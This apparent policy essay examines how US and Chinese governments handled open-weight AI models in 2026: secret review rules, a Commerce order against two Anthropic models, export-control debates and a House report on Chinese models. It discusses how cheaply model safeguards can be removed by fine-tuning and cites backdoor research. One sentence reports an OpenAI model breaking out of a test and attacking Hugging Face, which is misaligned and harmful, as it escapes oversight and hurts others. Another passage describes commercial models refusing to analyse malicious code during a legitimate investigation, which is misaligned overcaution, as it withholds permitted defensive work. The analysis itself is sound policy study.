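Several outlets reported the exemption at about the same time, so it is very probably real, but its exact scope is less certain. The Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) described an exemption for open models made by American companies. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) instead reported that the framework defines covered models as closed-source, which would exempt all open-weight models, including foreign ones. The difference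 matters little in practice, since Chinese developers are unlikely to volunteer their unreleased models to the American government.

Axios' sources added that the framework explicitly places no restrictions on open models after their release. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies the framework might include open models in future. Fortune (2026) reported that even firms that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model if they wanted to. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, has sued for information about the framework, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the choice of models among the things the public didn't know.

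Because the framework is secret, there is no official explanation of the exemption either. The reporter Ramkumar interpreted it as part of an effort to make AI safe without slowing innovation.

The exemption is hard to justify given the review's purpose. Thirty days' notice is more useful for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because the company running a closed model can add a filter or ban an account after release. The best defence is probably that American open-weight models trail the closed ones, so officials will usually have seen the same abilities in a closed model several months earlier. This is the runway that NTIA described, but it helps only if officials tested the closed model without its refusals and used the months to prepare, and the public can't check either condition.

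### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order for a voluntary review, his administration used a much stronger power. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, its most capable models. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times (2026). Lutnick didn't explain why the restriction was necessary, but he cited laws that let the government control civilian technology an adversary's military could use for intelligence.

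The restriction also applied to foreigners inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it couldn't check each user's nationality in real time.

Concern about jailbreaks seems to have prompted the restriction. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that it followed warnings from Amazon and other companies that people could jailbreak the models for malicious purposes. Nobody outside Anthropic could edit the weights, so removing model-level safeguards was not at issue.

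On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. He had considered "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and decided that Anthropic had appropriate safeguards. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks, according to a letter DW described. Within eighteen days the government withdrew two models worldwide, obtained commitments about their safeguards and allowed them back.

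Z.ai published GLM-5.2 during those eighteen days. CAISI gives the release date as 16 June, but *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts it one day after the restriction. Z.ai used the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and alter the model.

GLM-5.2 was less dangerous than the models Lutnick had restricted. In Z.ai's own tests, reported in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, also from DeepLearning.AI, it scored 24.4 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0 per cent for Mythos 5. But the same kind of letter would not have worked even if GLM-5.2 had been equally capable. Lutnick could order Anthropic to stop serving its models because every request passed through Anthropic's computers. Z.ai has no such control over copies of GLM-5.2 that people have downloaded.

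Z.ai is also a Chinese company, which is a separate obstacle. It was already on the Commerce Department's Entity List under its other name, Zhipu, but the list limits what Americans can sell to a company and doesn't stop the company from releasing its own models. The government might be able to intervene before an American developer published an equally dangerous model, though that would raise the First Amendment questions that NTIA left to the courts. After publication, the developer's nationality would make almost no difference to what anyone could do about the copies.

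Even the restriction on Anthropic rested on uncertain law. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog raises the question of whether a company has "exported" anything when a person abroad prompts its model and gets a reply. Tech Policy Press points out that the weights of such models normally stay in the United States, and users abroad get only access to the models' abilities. Published weights do cross the border, but export controls have so far not restricted them.

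### Arguments over export controls on weights

On 13 January 2025, shortly before Trump took office, the Biden administration issued a rule that required licences to export the weights of some advanced models. The rule exempted all open-weight models, as well as closed ones trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm King & Spalding. A company that kept a very capable model's weights secret could need permission to send them to one customer abroad, while a company that posted equally capable weights on the Internet needed none. The essay *The Open-Weight Paradox* takes its title from this result. The exemption makes some sense because nobody can realistically contain weights after publication, but it gave the most lenient treatment to the models whose safeguards are easiest to remove. Tech Policy Press reports that the Commerce Department doesn't currently enforce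 the rule.

The best argument for an export control is that release is permanent. Khawam holds that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they apply at the right points. Controls on the weights themselves have to apply before publication, while the developer can still withhold them. A licence requirement would let officials test the model with its refusals removed and, if it proved dangerous, keep it on the developer's servers, where filters and account bans work.

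Supporters of action against Chinese models also argue that the models' safeguards are weak to begin with. According to a commentary from CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, one DeepSeek model never refused when CAISI asked for help with hacking and online fraud, whereas similar American models nearly always refused. This is a good reason to worry about casual misuse, but it matters less for determined attackers, who could have removed the refusals from a better-protected open-weight model anyway.

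Critics of export controls on open weights argue in Just Security that developers would have to check who their users were, which would defeat the purpose of open access, and that the controls would do little about misuse by people inside the United States. A later article in Just Security adds that if American developers stopped publishing weights, most governments, universities and start-ups would still need models they could adapt, and would turn to Chinese ones.

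Hedlin extends that argument to safeguards. He accepts that users can often remove them easily and that nobody can recall a downloaded model, but he thinks a ban would leave the world with more dangerous models from elsewhere. He wants the United States to develop open-weight models with dangerous abilities removed and safeguards that are harder to strip out, then share the methods with China. The government would promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models met set standards for performance and safety. The proposal depends on research that hasn't succeeded yet, since no known safeguard survives enough fine-tuning. But it would reward tamper resistance, which NTIA's recommendations did not.

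Open weights also help defenders. After an OpenAI model broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate. According to Hall in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, American commercial models had refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so the refusals that hinder criminals also hindered Hugging Face's investigation.

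Whether a control on American weights would reduce risk depends mainly on what people can already download. If an American company wants to publish a model six months ahead of the best Chinese open-weight model, blocking it might give defenders about six months to fix their software, which could be very valuable. If the American model is no better than GLM-5.3, blocking it gains almost nothing, because an attacker can download GLM-5.3 and remove its refusals. Hedlin notes that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, so the second case is currently more common. A blanket control would therefore be hard to justify, but a power to stop an unusually capable release might still be worth having.

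The current dispute in Washington is largely about whether to restrict Chinese open models, rather than about the removal of safeguards. An article in Tech Policy Press traces it to administration officials' suggestions that they would restrict these models in retaliation for the alleged distillation of American ones. Lawfare reports that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said sanctions were "on the table", and that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. The Tech Policy Press article agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argues that open models should still be subject to duties to reduce risk. That is close to the EU's position, under which a developer may publish weights but must first show that the risks are acceptable.

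### The House chairmen's report

On 20 November 2026, House committee chairmen Andrew Garbarino (Homeland Security) and John Moolenaar (Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party) published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They had announced the investigation in April in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), which already listed distillation as a main concern.

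The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the chairmen's summary, says the investigation focused on where the models come from, their data and training, possible distillation, and how companies acquire them. The committees also asked whether American firms had an affordable alternative. The summary does not list the removal of safeguards among the subjects of the investigation.

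Much of the evidence concerns ordinary business use. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the committees requested documents and received briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. They also received classified briefings and held closed meetings with federal agencies, industry and academics. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American infrastructure, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). One is part of an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts. Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid a Chinese developer.

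The chairmen compare this with Huawei and ZTE, whose cheap telephone equipment spread through rural America before Congress set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. They think AI models will be harder to remove because people can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

In a passage about hacking, the chairmen write that because GLM-5.3's weights are public, people can remove its safeguards "for a few thousand dollars in compute". That is much more than the $200 Lermen and colleagues needed for Llama 2 in 2023, but it is plausible for a model with 753 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as Llama 2. A criminal group could easily afford either sum. The chairmen are right to mention removal, since GLM-5.3 is good enough at hacking for its refusals to matter.

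According to public reports, someone used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model to attack several South Korean banks in late September and early October. It is not clear whether the attacker had altered the model. GLM-5.2 built exploits for CAISI without any alteration, so attackers may not always need to remove a model's safeguards.

The committees' main worry about alteration is that a model adapted by an American company will keep the priorities its Chinese developer trained into it. One of their five findings is that ordinary tests may miss the resulting differences in behaviour. The worry about safeguard removal is nearly the reverse, that the developer's training won't last. Both worries can be justified, because fine-tuning easily undoes refusals but, as the *Sleeper Agents* experiments found, doesn't reliably remove a deliberately hidden fault.

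The chairmen group their recommendations under five aims:

- build an American alternative
- find out which models are running
- share information about threats and strengthen defences
- impose costs on illicit distillation
- set lasting rules and work with allies

Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

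These measures fit a concern about dependence and hidden behaviour. Banning a power company from using a Chinese model would keep the model's flaws out of the company, but it wouldn't stop a hacker from attacking it with an altered copy. Better defences would help against that hacker, whichever model he used. Building American open-weight models would give businesses another supplier, but people could remove those models' safeguards too unless they proved more durable.

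### China's support for open weights

Chinese leaders have promoted open models as national policy. The House chairmen quote a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". On 17 July 2026, a day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". He also warned about the pace of AI, and The Wire China (2026) suggests that Beijing may now need to limit a policy that has suited both it and the industry.

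The expected benefits to China are largely industrial. A paper from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, argues that cheap open models help Chinese factories and logistics companies adopt AI, and that their use produces data for improving the next models. The House chairmen see the release of open models as a plan to make other countries dependent on China. They also mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If it did, competition with the United States would be at least as likely a motive as safety, because the restriction would also keep valuable technology in China.

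China also has official guidance on AI risks, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025. It isn't legally binding, so it does not by itself require developers to withhold a model's weights.

Z.ai's two-week delay in publishing GLM-5.3's weights is the clearest example of a Chinese developer waiting for safety reasons. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says the company chose to wait so that vetted security partners could evaluate the model first, and Axios also attributed the decision to Z.ai in August. Neither mentions a government order. The government may have pressured Z.ai privately, particularly given how much influence it has over Chinese companies, but the available evidence suggests that the developer made the decision itself.

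Z.ai's delay resembled the early access for trusted partners in Trump's June order, which reportedly doesn't extend to American open-weight models. The delay gave defenders a little time but no protection against later removal of the refusals. While it was in effect, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, but tests by Anthropic and Japan have since supported the claim that GLM-5.3 is unusually good at hacking.

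How Z.ai made GLM-5.3 is also relevant to any government considering restrictions on weights. The company fine-tuned GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, on a larger and more varied set of tasks, and the ExploitBench score rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent. Few other groups have the staff and computing power to repeat this, but a well-funded state could try it with the copy of GLM-5.2 it already has, even if Z.ai had never published GLM-5.3. A government that judges a model only by what it can do on the day of release may therefore underestimate what it could do after further training, even if the government tests it without refusals.
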